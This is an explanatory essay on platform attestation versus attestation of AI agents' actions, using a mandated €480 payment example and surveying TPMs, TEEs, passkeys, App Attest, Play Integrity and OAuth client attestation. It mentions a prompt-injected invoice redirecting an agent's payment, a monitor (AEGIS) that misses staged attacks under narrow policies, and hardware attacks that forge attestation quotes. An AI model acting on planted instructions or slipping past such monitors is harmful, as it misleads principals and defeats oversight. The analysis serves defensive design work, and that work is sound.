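# Attesting a platform and attesting an agent's action: what each proves and what each leaves unverified

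## Agents, platforms and the meanings of attestation

Remote attestation is a computer security technique in which a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. A bank might refuse to transact with a system that cannot supply such evidence, and a hospital might refuse to send it medical records. Both examples come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which supplies a common vocabulary for the field. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols, published it in 2023 as an informational document, not a standard.

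Attestation is older than the AI systems to which engineers now apply it. An agent is a software system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, accounts or interfaces. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents built on large language models. The model takes in instructions and plans a next step. Surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's output into an action, such as a call to a payment interface, and returns the result to the model, which plans again. The harness may pause at set points for a person's approval. Without these pauses, a payment may go through before anyone has looked at it.

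This loop changes how much anyone can learn by inspecting software. Knowing a payroll program's exact code is nearly enough to predict what it will do with a given list of salaries, but this is not true of an agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

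An agent acts on behalf of, and under the authority of, a person or organisation called its principal. The principal can set out that authority in a mandate, a signed grant with limits, such as permission to pay one supplier up to a set sum.

### Digests, signatures and protected hardware

A digest is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from a file or message. Changing one character of the file changes the digest completely, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. Comparing two digests therefore shows whether the files match. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), an individual proposal without IETF endorsement, adds two cautions. The parties must agree on the exact bytes, because two programs that write the same payment details in different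 formats will get different digests. A digest also hides very little when the text behind it is easy to guess, since anyone who suspects a payment of a certain amount to a certain supplier can compute the digest of that guess and see whether it matches.

A digital signature ties a message to a private key, which only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that exact message, but the check reveals nothing else about the signer. Sokolov observes that when an agent's software signs a record of what it did, the signature proves that a key available to that software signed the record, but not what the software was.

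Signatures do not expire by themselves, so an old signed answer could pass for a new one. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, an unpredictable value, and requires the other side to include it in the signed reply. A recording of an earlier reply will contain the earlier nonce. The protection works only if the checking party compares the returned nonce with the one it sent.

Ordinary software makes a poor witness to its own condition, because an intruder who has altered it can alter its reports as well. Two kinds of hardware reduce the problem:

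- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component, often a small separate chip, that stores measurements and signs them. A measurement is a digest of code or configuration that the platform records, typically as the machine starts. The TPM does not go looking for anything. As Birkholz and colleagues stress, some other component has to feed it the values.
- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area for running code, which shields that code from other software on the same machine. Many TEEs can also produce signed measurements of the code inside them.

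The resulting signed statement, called a quote, lists the platform's measurements and has room for a short piece of data from the caller, usually a nonce. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the digests that approved software should produce.

### Three roles and a passport

RATS divides remote attestation among three roles, and Birkholz and colleagues explain one arrangement of them by analogy with a passport. A citizen takes a birth certificate and an application form to the passport agency, which examines them and issues a passport. At the airport, an immigration officer looks at the passport and decides whether to let the traveller in.

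The citizen corresponds to the Attester, the system that produces claims, called Evidence, about itself. The agency corresponds to the Verifier, which appraises the Evidence and issues a signed finding, the Attestation Result. The officer corresponds to the Relying Party, which acts on that finding. When capitalized, these words have only these technical meanings.

An immigration officer can check a passport without seeing the holder's birth certificate, and may refuse entry even if the passport is genuine. A Relying Party likewise applies its own policy to the Attestation Result. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the Attester, from trust, which is a choice another party makes about the Attester. One company can perform more than one role. A service that appraises Evidence itself, for example, is both Verifier and Relying Party.

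### What people mean by "attestation"

Writers on AI agents use "attestation" in at least three senses, and a statement that is true in one sense can be false in another.

In the RATS sense, attestation concerns the state of a machine. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how organisations govern machine identities, describes it as cryptographic proof to a remote verifier that a computing environment is running specific, measured code in an unmodified state. The unambiguous name for this is "platform attestation", and it covers only what the platform measured.

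In software engineering and identity law, an attestation can be a signed statement of almost any fact. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for software supply chain security, defines one as an authenticated statement about a piece of software and distinguishes it from platform checks, saying it is "not to be confused with a remote attestation". In the format set out in in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement identifies its subjects by digest and contains a claim and an identifier for the claim's type. The same format can hold "this program passed its tests" or "this company compiled this program". European identity rules also apply the word to people and organisations. EU Digital Identity Wallet's *ANNEX 1* defines an attestation as an electronic form that allows others to authenticate attributes. A valid professional licence would be an example.

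None of these statements requires special hardware, or even a running machine. Their truth depends on the issuer. Reid and colleagues define attestation broadly, as a verifiable claim about an agent, a tool or a piece of content that a counterparty can use "without trusting the issuer on its word". A signature alone does not meet that condition. A signature on a test report shows which laboratory's key signed the report, but to conclude that the laboratory ran the test, a reader must trust the laboratory or find further evidence.

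Two kinds of signed statement are particularly important for agents. An action record describes an action, the authority cited for it and its reported outcome. A receipt also describes an action, but it is signed by the service that received or performed the action rather than by the agent's operator.

More recently, "attestation" has come to cover an agent's actions. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built AEGIS, a monitoring system for agents on supercomputing clusters. Each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools its task allows it to use, and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's file accesses, network connections and program launches, and by default sends a signed bundle of these records to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares them with the profile and returns a verdict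 on a scale from compliance to critical violation. Li and colleagues note that their system "changes the attested object", from code and platform state to observed actions.

A finding of this sort can be no better than the profile behind it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action the profile omits does not count as a violation. In their controlled tests, AEGIS detected all four staged attacks when all its checks were switched on, but none under a minimal policy that covered only file paths.

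Some uses of the term are looser still. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work across organisations, has an "attestation plane" that compares the agent's model, its tools and a digest of its standing instructions with approved versions just before the model runs. The comparison takes place inside the same process, with no signature or remote party. The paper acknowledges this and says that a full system would also measure the program file, its container and the host machine. The check may well catch a swapped tool, but it would give an outside bank nothing to verify.

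The phrase "attested agent" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the sense. It might describe an agent whose machine reported approved code, one about which somebody signed a certificate, or one that has so far stayed within a monitor's limits.

### A payment of €480

A company signs a mandate that lets its agent pay one named supplier up to €500 in total before 18:00. The agent sends a payment instruction for €480 to a payment service.

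The company is the principal. The machine that runs the agent can act as an Attester. The payment service, which must decide whether to carry out the instruction, is the Relying Party. It is also the point of effect, the place where a request becomes a change in the world, because it moves the money. The Verifier is a party whose findings the service accepts, and may be the service itself.

Sokolov works through nearly the same simple case, with a single supplier, a fixed maximum and an expiry time. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases that agents make on behalf of users, contains a fuller version. If the user will be absent, they approve a set of constraints in advance. The agent later assembles a specific purchase and signs it with its own key, and the parties who must approve the purchase check it against the constraints. The merchant's side returns signed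 receipts. Because the specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker, it adds safeguards that make tampering with messages evident. It also requires the approving parties to check purchases with deterministic code, not a language model, even if they use one elsewhere.

Five questions arise about the €480:

1. **What software was running?** The agent's machine held a model or a connection to one, a harness, an operating system and firmware when it produced the instruction. Any of these might have differed from the version that the company approved.
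2. **Who sent this message?** The instruction reached the payment service over a network. It might have come from the company's agent, from another program with access to the same key, or from an outsider who stole that key. Shared keys are common: according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run agents on them, and only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own.
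3. **Was the act permitted?** This concerns the instruction and the mandate: the payee, the sum, the deadline, and anything the agent had already spent.
4. **Did it happen as reported?** The agent may tell the company that it paid €480. The transfer may have gone through, failed, or gone through twice.
5. **Did the principal want it?** A company can authorise payments to a supplier and still not want this one, for instance because the goods never arrived.

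AP2's introduction gives a shorter list of questions, under the headings of authorization, authenticity and accountability. Authorization concerns whether the user gave the agent authority for this purchase. Authenticity concerns whether the request reflects what the user intended, free of the model's errors. Security engineers more often use "authenticity" for the origin of a message, but a payment instruction can have a genuine origin and still be a mistake. Accountability, meaning who answers for a wrong transaction, depends on evidence about several of these matters and on law.

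Evidence that a platform is sound does not show that an agent's action is permitted, or the reverse. For example, an agent may run on a machine where every program matches its reference value, yet open an invoice, follow text that a fraudster planted in it (prompt injection), and instruct the service to send €480 to the fraudster's account. That payment is forbidden, although the machine is sound. Conversely, an intruder may control a machine without having touched the payments. If that machine sends an instruction at 17:00 to pay the named supplier €480, and this is the first payment under the mandate, the mandate permits it even though the machine should not be trusted.

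One of Sokolov's proposed test cases resembles the forbidden payment. In it, someone pairs an action with the wrong mandate. The appraisal of the platform can stay positive while the application's own rules return "Unauthorised". Sokolov did not run the test, but the reasoning does not depend on an experiment, because a software check compares digests of programs, which do not contain the payee's name.

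## What attestation of a platform establishes

Before the payment service acts on the €480 instruction, it may require the agent's machine to attest. Platform attestation addresses the first of the five questions: what software was running. The process begins when the machine starts up.

### From power-on to a decision

When a computer starts, a small program in read-only memory loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts applications, including the agent's harness. In the layered scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, each layer measures the next one before starting it. The read-only program computes a digest of the bootloader, the bootloader computes a digest of the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. An altered bootloader could misreport the kernel, but the read-only program would already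 have recorded the alteration. The scheme therefore depends on the bootloader being unable to edit that record. Nothing measures the read-only program, so the Verifier has to rely on someone's assurance about it, usually the manufacturer's. Engineers call such a component a root of trust.

A TPM keeps the record in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. To add a measurement, the TPM joins it to the register's current value and replaces that value with a digest of the two together:

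new = H(old || measurement)

If the register starts at zero, measuring a bootloader *b* sets it to H(0 || *b*), where H is the digest function and || means joining end to end. Measuring a kernel *k* then sets it to H(H(0 || *b*) || *k*). A different bootloader would change the first value and therefore every later one. A tampered kernel can extend the register further once it is running, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that would bring the register to the value an approved boot produces.

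The Verifier cannot tell from the final value alone which components went into it, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The Verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the final value. TEEs work in much the same way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a TEE's measurement as typically a chain of digests of the code and data the TEE loads.

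The Verifier sends a nonce. The TPM or TEE returns a quote that includes the nonce and is signed with an attestation key that should never leave the hardware.

The Verifier makes four checks on the response. It confirms that the signature matches the measurements and that the nonce is the one it sent. It looks for an Endorsement, a statement in which a party such as the manufacturer vouches for the device. This may be a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the hardware. Finally, it compares the measurements with its reference values. A policy can require an exact match, but Birkholz and colleagues also allow it to accept any value from a list, any value within a range, or a value that agrees with another claim in the same Evidence.

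If the Evidence passes, the Verifier signs an Attestation Result, which may be a simple yes or a fuller description of the machine. The payment service assumes by default that the machine does not comply, and applies its own policy to the result. For example, it could accept any approved kernel for a €20 payment but require the latest version for a €480 payment.

### Two routes to the Relying Party

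In the passport model, the agent's machine gets the result from the Verifier and presents it to the payment service. In RATS's background-check model, the machine sends its Evidence to the payment service instead. The service forwards the Evidence to the Verifier without interpreting it and receives the result.

The background-check model is essential where freshness matters most, according to *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working draft that expired in September 2026. The draft considers the passport model better for performance and for cases where the Relying Party cannot reach the Verifier.

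The routes also expose different information. Evidence can include firmware versions and other details that would help an attacker choose a weakness to exploit. A background check may reveal those details to the Relying Party, and it lets the Verifier see which parties are dealing with each other.

### How old the evidence is

Newly signed Evidence can contain old information. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways of dating Evidence. A signed timestamp gives its age directly, but only if the machine has a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs have none inside the protected area. The second method relies on a distributor that sends everyone a new identifier at intervals. Evidence containing the latest identifier is taken to be recent, but an attacker who delays these messages can make old Evidence pass for new. The third method, a nonce, needs neither a clock on the machine nor a distributor,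 but it shows only that the signature is recent.

Suppose that the agent's machine started at 09:00 and measured its kernel then. At 17:00 the Verifier sends a nonce, and two seconds later it appraises the reply. The signature is at most two seconds old, while the kernel measurement is eight hours old. The RFC gives a test that takes in both intervals:

(time of appraisal − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measuring) < threshold

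The Verifier measures the first interval with its own clock and the machine reports the second, so the two clocks need not agree. Here the intervals add up to eight hours and about two seconds, which would exceed a one-hour threshold. The test depends on the machine reporting the second interval accurately, so the Verifier needs some reason to believe that figure.

### What a positive result supports

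A positive result supports the claim that a genuine platform of an accepted make signed a reply to the Verifier's nonce, and that by then it had loaded code and configuration whose measurements satisfy the Verifier's policy.

Attestation is unreliable evidence of what a platform loaded if the signing key has leaked, if one layer measured the next wrongly, or if the reference values are mistaken. Even without these failures, it doesn't show that the machine is running properly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for isolating virtual machines, states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A program can load unaltered and still contain a flaw that lets an intruder in later.

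A platform can satisfy a policy and still be insecure. Mihalcea and colleagues caution that a "valid" attestation means only that the Evidence is authentic and correctly signed. The Relying Party still needs a clear policy on which software versions and settings are acceptable. If that policy accepts a kernel with a known vulnerability, machines running that kernel will pass.

### Why RATS attests the platform and not the act

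The proposition mentions no payee, sum or deadline. An argument from four features of RATS explains why:

1. Evidence consists of claims about a Target Environment, the part of the machine under examination. Birkholz and colleagues specify that these claims reveal its operational status, health, configuration or construction. A payment instruction is something that the environment sends out, and does not fit comfortably under any of these headings.
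2. The Verifier needs values to compare with the claims, and it needs them in advance. A software publisher can compute the digest of a kernel on the day of release, and the same digest will serve for every machine that runs it. Nobody can publish the digest of an instruction that an agent has yet to compose.
3. An Attester may keep an Attestation Result and show it to several Relying Parties. If the agent's machine obtains a result at 16:00, it might present it to a bank at 16:05 and to the payment service at 17:00. The result cannot be a finding about requests that did not exist when the Verifier signed it. In the example timelines in the RFC's appendix, the requested operation likewise comes last, after the Relying Party has appraised the result.
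4. The Relying Party makes the authorisation decision. It does so under its own policy, and the result is one of the things it takes into account.

An ordinary Attestation Result is therefore a finding about the requester. The Relying Party can use it to judge a request, but has to get the facts about the request elsewhere.

The second premise is weaker than the others. Since a policy can accept a range of values, a Verifier could in principle approve any payment from €0 to €500 without knowing the exact sum in advance. Someone would still have to set the €500 limit for this agent and this supplier. The principal has a basis for choosing that limit and sets it in the mandate, whereas the chip manufacturer and the software publisher, who supply reference values for platforms, have none.

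Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with a company that attests laptops before letting them onto its network. A policy based only on the manufacturer and the software would admit every healthy laptop of that make, including a stranger's. To admit only laptops it legally owns, the company needs information specific to each device, such as a public key. Agents raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a thousand customers run the same harness on the same type of cloud machine, a result that describes only the platform fits all of them, and the payment service cannot tell from it whose agent sent the instruction.

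*Who Governs the Machine?* draws on earlier work to argue that, for a service with fixed code and a deterministic execution path, attesting the underlying system effectively attests the service's behaviour. That seems right if the Relying Party also knows the input, as with the payroll program and its list of salaries. An agent is not such a service, because nobody can fully specify the model's reasoning when the machine takes its measurements. The paper describes the gap between assurance about the system and assurance about what the agent does on it as an open research problem.

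### The case for a wider reading

Some of the RFC's text supports the opposite reading. Its abstract describes the model as neutral toward the content of claims, and its definition of Evidence allows telemetry and inferences alongside measurements and configuration data. Telemetry is data that a running system reports about its own operation, which could include a log of payments. AEGIS, Li and colleagues' monitor for supercomputing clusters, already sends signed records of agents' actions to a verifier.

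The RFC also lists the control of critical infrastructure as a use of attestation. Power grids, traffic controls and chemical plants take commands over networks, and their operators want only authorised code and users to control them. Birkholz and colleagues write that equipment can use attestation to accept commands only from "requesters that are within policy". They also mention assurances that requesters and actors "act on applicable policies", which is close to a claim about how they behave.

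In this example, the Attester is the device or application that wants to control the equipment. If a chemical plant following the scheme receives a command to open a valve, and the Attester supplies the usual measurements, the plant learns that the command comes from an approved controller in an approved state. The plant still needs its own rules and sensors to determine whether it is safe to open that valve while the tank is full.

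The RATS architecture does not forbid claims about acts, but engineers normally measure code and configuration. To attest an agent's acts, they would need an Attesting Environment (the part of the machine that collects and signs the claims) that observes each act, and a standard for telling good acts from bad. The architecture also requires that a Target Environment be unable to misreport its trustworthiness to the Attesting Environment, so a harness that writes its own list of payments does not qualify.

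### What can change without a new digest

A platform's attestation can become outdated because, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, the machine's state may change immediately after it produces Evidence, and the Verifier's policies may change too. A shorter time limit leaves less time for such changes but can't rule them out.

Mihalcea and colleagues propose that a Relying Party request new Evidence during a long connection, either periodically or before a sensitive step. In one example, an AI agent must supply fresh evidence of its state before a remote service authorises a high-privilege action. This helps only if the new Evidence covers things that can change, since re-signing at 17:00 the digests taken at 09:00 adds little. The draft suggests including both settings that can change while the machine runs and new measurements of critical system files.

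An agent has more changeable parts than most software. As Mihalcea and colleagues point out, the choice of model, the enabled tools and the prompt template (the fixed text around each request to the model) can all change while the program file stays the same, and usually change more often than the platform is updated. Suppose a company's standing instruction to its agent is "ask a manager before paying a new invoice", and an employee changes it to "pay new invoices promptly". The agent will behave differently, but if the instruction is stored in a database that no layer measures, quotes from before and after the edit will contain identical measurements.

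Developers can include some of this configuration in the measurement. Bicakci proposes a system in which a public agency uses a language model to help evaluate grant applications. When the TEE starts, it measures the program that runs the model, the model's weights (or a verifiable pointer to them), the scoring rubric and the prompt template. An independent verifier compares the result with a manifest that the agency signed and placed in a public log when it adopted the policy. If someone substitutes another model or rubric, the measurement no longer matches the manifest. Bicakci states explicitly that the system would show that the rubric was used consistently, but not whether the rubric is any good.

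The design suits a task in which the agency can apply the same instructions to thousands of applications, but it is harder to use with an agent that picks up new tools and instructions as it works. *Who Governs the Machine?* offers a speculative, partial solution in which a developer fixes the set of tools at the start of a session, so that the initial measurement can include them all. A Relying Party could then check that the agent had those tools and no others. *Who Governs the Machine?* adds that individually harmless tools may be dangerous together, as when an agent combines several legitimate ones to extract confidential data.

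The model may not run on the attested machine. In RATS, the Attesting Environment and the Target Environment are within the same entity, so when a harness sends prompts over the network to a model provider, the local machine can measure the harness and perhaps the address it calls, but not the model. The provider could replace the model without changing any local measurement.

A provider can attest its own servers. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and provides a policy specifying the approved model, runtime and system prompt, which anyone can verify. A payment service would then need Evidence about two machines and a reason to believe that this agent had used that model. RATS allows a lead Attester to gather Evidence from the other parts of a composite device. However, the RFC's examples are routers, while an agent's operator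 and its model provider are often separate companies.

### Trust in the manufacturer and the Verifier

A Relying Party that accepts attestation needs to trust the machine's administrators less, but it takes on other dependencies. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that users of AMD's technology must trust that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys safe, distributes authentic certificates, and has left no exploitable flaw in the firmware of its security processor. They must also trust the standard cryptographic methods the design uses. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on protected virtual machines in data centres, describes a similar dependence on Intel for its equivalent technology.

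Platform attestation also depends on the Verifier. A Relying Party typically stores the Verifier's public key and accepts results signed with the matching private key. An attacker who can change the Verifier's policy or reference values can therefore get a compromised machine approved without forging anything. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a cautious Relying Party make the Verifier attest first. The Relying Party then has to appraise that Evidence itself, which requires obtaining reference values for the Verifier.

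Bicakci identifies a conflict of interest when the organisation under scrutiny also maintains the list of approved digests, and prefers an independent custodian. Many companies that deploy agents could face the same conflict. If a company writes its own harness, an outsider may have to get the approved version's digest from the company, and may be unable to tell from the digest alone what the harness does.

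### Attacks on the hardware since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware protections behind these quotes. Their targets include Intel SGX, which isolates part of an application, and Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which isolate whole virtual machines. Several of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between the processor and a memory module.

The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, disclosed in 2025, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, disclosed that October, also worked on DDR5, the type in current servers, using an interposer that SecurityWeek priced at under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail researchers extracted secret attestation keys by observing encrypted memory traffic, in some cases from fully updated machines in trusted status. They also showed how an attacker could use such keys to defeat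 Nvidia's GPU safeguards and run AI workloads without protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, they forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

Intel replied in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. According to the forum post, AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware updates.

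*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack that falsifies what an attestation key signs without extracting the key. The attacker needs control of the server's system software and one brief visit to install a device with $159 worth of parts. When the processor writes a new value to memory, the device makes the memory keep the old one. The processor does not detect the failed write, and encryption does not expose it, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers took a virtual machine under their own control and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. Intel's trusted firmware then returned a valid report containing the false measurement.

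The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones only read its data. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's technology and that a simple software patch is not feasible. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings but placed the attack outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

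A manufacturer may reasonably decline to promise protection against everyone who can open the case, but the exclusion matters more here than it would for an office computer because buyers use these products to protect data from the cloud provider itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker might reach a server through data-centre technicians, tampering during delivery, or legally compelled access.

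Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD acknowledged this one as a vulnerability and listed firmware updates for it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors. AMD had tied those keys to firmware versions so that nobody could return a machine to old, vulnerable firmware undetected. A machine with a compromised root secret may therefore pass as updated without being secure.

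How far a quote can be trusted after such an attack depends on who could have carried it out. Someone who has extracted a key can sign any measurements with any nonce, and all four of the Verifier's checks will pass. The attacker does not need access to the machine that the Verifier is trying to check. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts the key from their own machine and poses as a server in a reputable organisation's data centre. This can succeed because, as *Proof of Cloud* observes, Intel's and AMD's attestation reports do not show where the machine is.

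Birkholz and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They note that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so an owner may want to run an Endorser that vouches only for the owner's devices. *TEE Anchor* proposes an endorsement of this kind from the organisation that manages the machine. A Verifier that requires this endorsement will reject a key from a stranger's server, but it has to trust the organisation's physical security and its staff.

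In the €480 example, a quote keeps much of its value if the payment service is worried about intruders on the network and the agent runs on patched hardware in a well-guarded data centre. If the service is worried about the company itself, and the machine is in the company's server room, the quote adds little to the company's own assurances.

A genuine quote from a sound machine can also be attached to the wrong connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, summarising a report in The Register, describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who is also an author of the IETF draft. A client could verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.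 The IETF draft calls for Evidence bound to both the connection and the machine's identifier. Without a sound binding, a payment service could hold a genuine quote from one machine and an instruction from another.

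## Requests signed by an attested device

A cryptographic key can link an instruction to a machine. The device generates a key pair and keeps the private key. Someone the payment service trusts attests that the key belongs to a genuine device running a recognised program, and the service stores the public key. The device then signs its requests, and the service checks each signature against the stored key. Engineers call this proof of possession because the signature shows, without revealing the private key, that the sender can use it.

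Signing requests with an attested device addresses the second question about the €480, which was who sent the message. How well it answers that question depends on what the device signs, which varies considerably among the schemes in use.

### Registration and login with WebAuthn

Web Authentication (WebAuthn) is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard behind passkeys, which replace passwords with key pairs. The current version, *Web Authentication* (2026), places the private key in an authenticator, which may be a USB security key, a protected chip in a phone or laptop, or ordinary software on a general-purpose computer. A website may want to know which kind is in use because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the user's device, not the server, checks the fingerprint or PIN.

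At registration, the website sends a challenge (a nonce). The user makes a gesture, such as touching a sensor, and the authenticator creates a key pair for that website only. It returns the public key and, if the site asks for one, an attestation of the authenticator's provenance and characteristics. The attestation's signature covers the new public key, the challenge and the website's origin (roughly, its address).

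At each later login, the site sends a new challenge, the user makes another gesture, and the authenticator signs an assertion. The assertion contains the challenge and some data from the authenticator. W3C specifies that it also covers the origin, so a fraudulent site cannot pass it on to the real site. It contains no new attestation of the hardware, so the site relies on what it recorded about the hardware at registration.

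An ordinary login assertion does not cover what the user does next. In W3C's sample login, the server ends with its usual steps after a successful login, such as setting a cookie, which the browser sends with every later request. Suppose an employee logs in to the payment service at 09:00 and the €480 instruction arrives with that cookie at 17:00. The login signature does not cover the instruction's contents, so a thief with a copy of the cookie or an agent working in the same browser could have written the instruction.

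### App Attest

Apple's App Attest can sign individual requests. Apple built it to counter modified copies of an app that send valid-looking requests to a server. *Protege tus apps con App Attest*, a session from Apple's 2026 developer conference, gives falsified quiz answers and injected game cheats as examples.

The app first creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of Apple's hardware, and asks Apple to attest it. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists the checks that the developer's server should make. The server follows the certificates up to Apple's root and confirms that the attestation incorporates its own challenge. It checks which app holds the key, the app's version, and whether the app came from the App Store, a test programme or elsewhere. On a Mac, the server must also check for a fixed value that indicates two system protections are switched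 on. None of these steps compares a digest of the app's code with a reference value, so the server relies on Apple to identify the app correctly.

After that, the app can attach an assertion to any request. It packages the request as "client data", and App Attest signs the following value, where H and || have the same meanings as before:

H(authenticator data || H(client data))

The authenticator data contain a digest of the app's identifier and a counter that increases with each assertion. If the client data contain the payee, the sum and the server's latest challenge, changing the sum from €480 to €4,800 invalidates the signature. The server recomputes the digests from the request it received and verifies the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the counter has increased since the last assertion.

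The function that produces an assertion receives only a digest of the client data, so App Attest cannot distinguish a payment from a quiz answer and signs whichever digest the app supplies. The procedure also does not require the user to do anything, so a valid assertion may accompany a payment that the app sent without the user's knowledge.

### Play Integrity

In Google's equivalent for Android, Play Integrity, the app computes a digest of its request, called the request hash, and sends it to Google to ask for a token. Google returns a signed and encrypted token containing the hash and Google's verdicts on the device and the app. The app passes the token to its own server, which sends it to Google for decryption and then decides what to do. In RATS terms, Google is the Verifier and the app's server is the Relying Party.

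The request hash is optional but recommended. Google's *Make a standard API request* warns that without it the token is bound "only to the device, but not to the specific request". An attacker could then attach a genuine token to a different request. If the hash is included, the server computes its own hash of the request and rejects the request if the two differ.

The developer decides what goes into that digest. If it includes the payment amount and the supplier's name but omits the account number, someone who intercepts the request can change the account number to redirect the money, and the digests will still match.

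Google also limits replay by returning empty verdicts when a server tries to decrypt the same token repeatedly. In its *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, Google tells developers to have the server check the request details and confirm that Google Play recognises the app before it evaluates the device. Some device information may be older than the request because Google caches it in advance, for example when the app launches.

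### OAuth client attestation

App Attest and Play Integrity are for apps on Apple and Android devices. An agent on a company's server might instead gain access through OAuth, a framework in which an authorisation server gives a program a token to present to other services. *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) proposes a way to attest the program that requests or uses such a token. It is an IETF working draft, and its October 2026 version has working-group consensus but is not yet a published standard.

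The program generates a key pair and sends the public key to a Client Attester, typically the developer's backend, along with any evidence the Client Attester requires about the program's software and hardware. The Client Attester returns a signed Client Attestation that contains the public key, the program's OAuth identifier and an expiry time. The names are confusing because the Client Attester corresponds to the Verifier in RATS, and the program corresponds to the Attester.

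Looker and colleagues deliberately don't specify what evidence a Client Attester must require, so one may insist on a hardware quote while another accepts much less. They also allow deployments with no backend, in which the program acts as its own Client Attester and the attestation contains only the program's own claims about itself. In every case, they advise a server to rely on the claims only as far as it trusts their issuer.

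The program signs a new proof of possession for each request. The proof must include the intended server's name, a unique identifier, the time of signing and the server's challenge, if there is one. The server checks that a Client Attester it trusts signed the attestation, that the key in the attestation verifies the proof, that the proof names this server as the recipient, and that neither the attestation nor the proof is too old. It should also check whether the proof has been sent before.

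The required fields do not include the payee, the sum or any digest of the request's contents. One variant uses DPoP, an existing OAuth mechanism, which adds the web address and the HTTP method of the request. This adds little protection for payments, because instructions for €480 and €4,800 would normally go to the same address by the same method. A developer could add a digest of the instruction as an extra field. But the draft requires servers to ignore fields they do not recognize, so the digest protects nothing unless the payment service has agreed to check it.

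A program can reuse one Client Attestation for many requests until it expires, so the expiry time limits how long the program can go without a new appraisal. The sample attestation in the draft, which is only illustrative, expires 24 years after it was issued.

### From a valid signature to a sender

Suppose that the €480 instruction arrives with a valid signature from an attested key. To conclude that the company's payment program sent it, the service needs three premises:

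1. The private key exists only on the attested device.
2. Only the intended program can use the key.
3. The signed bytes are the request that the service carried out.

Synced passkeys break the first premise by design, because the user's other devices also hold the key. W3C calls these passkeys "multi-device credentials" and distinguishes them from device-bound passkeys, such as those on a security key that an employer mails to its staff. Theft can also break the premise, particularly if the key is stored in ordinary software. An attacker who has extracted a device's attestation key can vouch for a signing key that has never been inside protected hardware. According to 9to5Google (2024), Google told developers that year that it would adjust its verdicts if it had evidence that a key was compromised, but this cannot help until someone notices the compromise.

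The second premise fails if an attacker controls the operating system or can run code inside the program. The attacker can then ask the chip for signatures without extracting the key. Apple warns that a compromised device could serve assertions to many modified copies of an app, and it offers developers a fraud metric as a countermeasure. Apple's conference session describes the metric as an approximate 30-day count of the attested keys on one device. This count will probably reveal a device that serves hundreds of modified copies, but probably not one that signs a single fraudulent payment.

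Outsiders may also find it hard to judge how well a platform enforces exclusive use. In *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application using App Attest?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked how Apple detects an unofficial copy of an app. An Apple support engineer replied that he did not know and that, as far as he could tell, Apple's platform security guide did not cover App Attest.

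The third premise depends on the scheme and on how the developer uses it. In the table below, someone changes the sum from €480 to €4,800 after the device signs.

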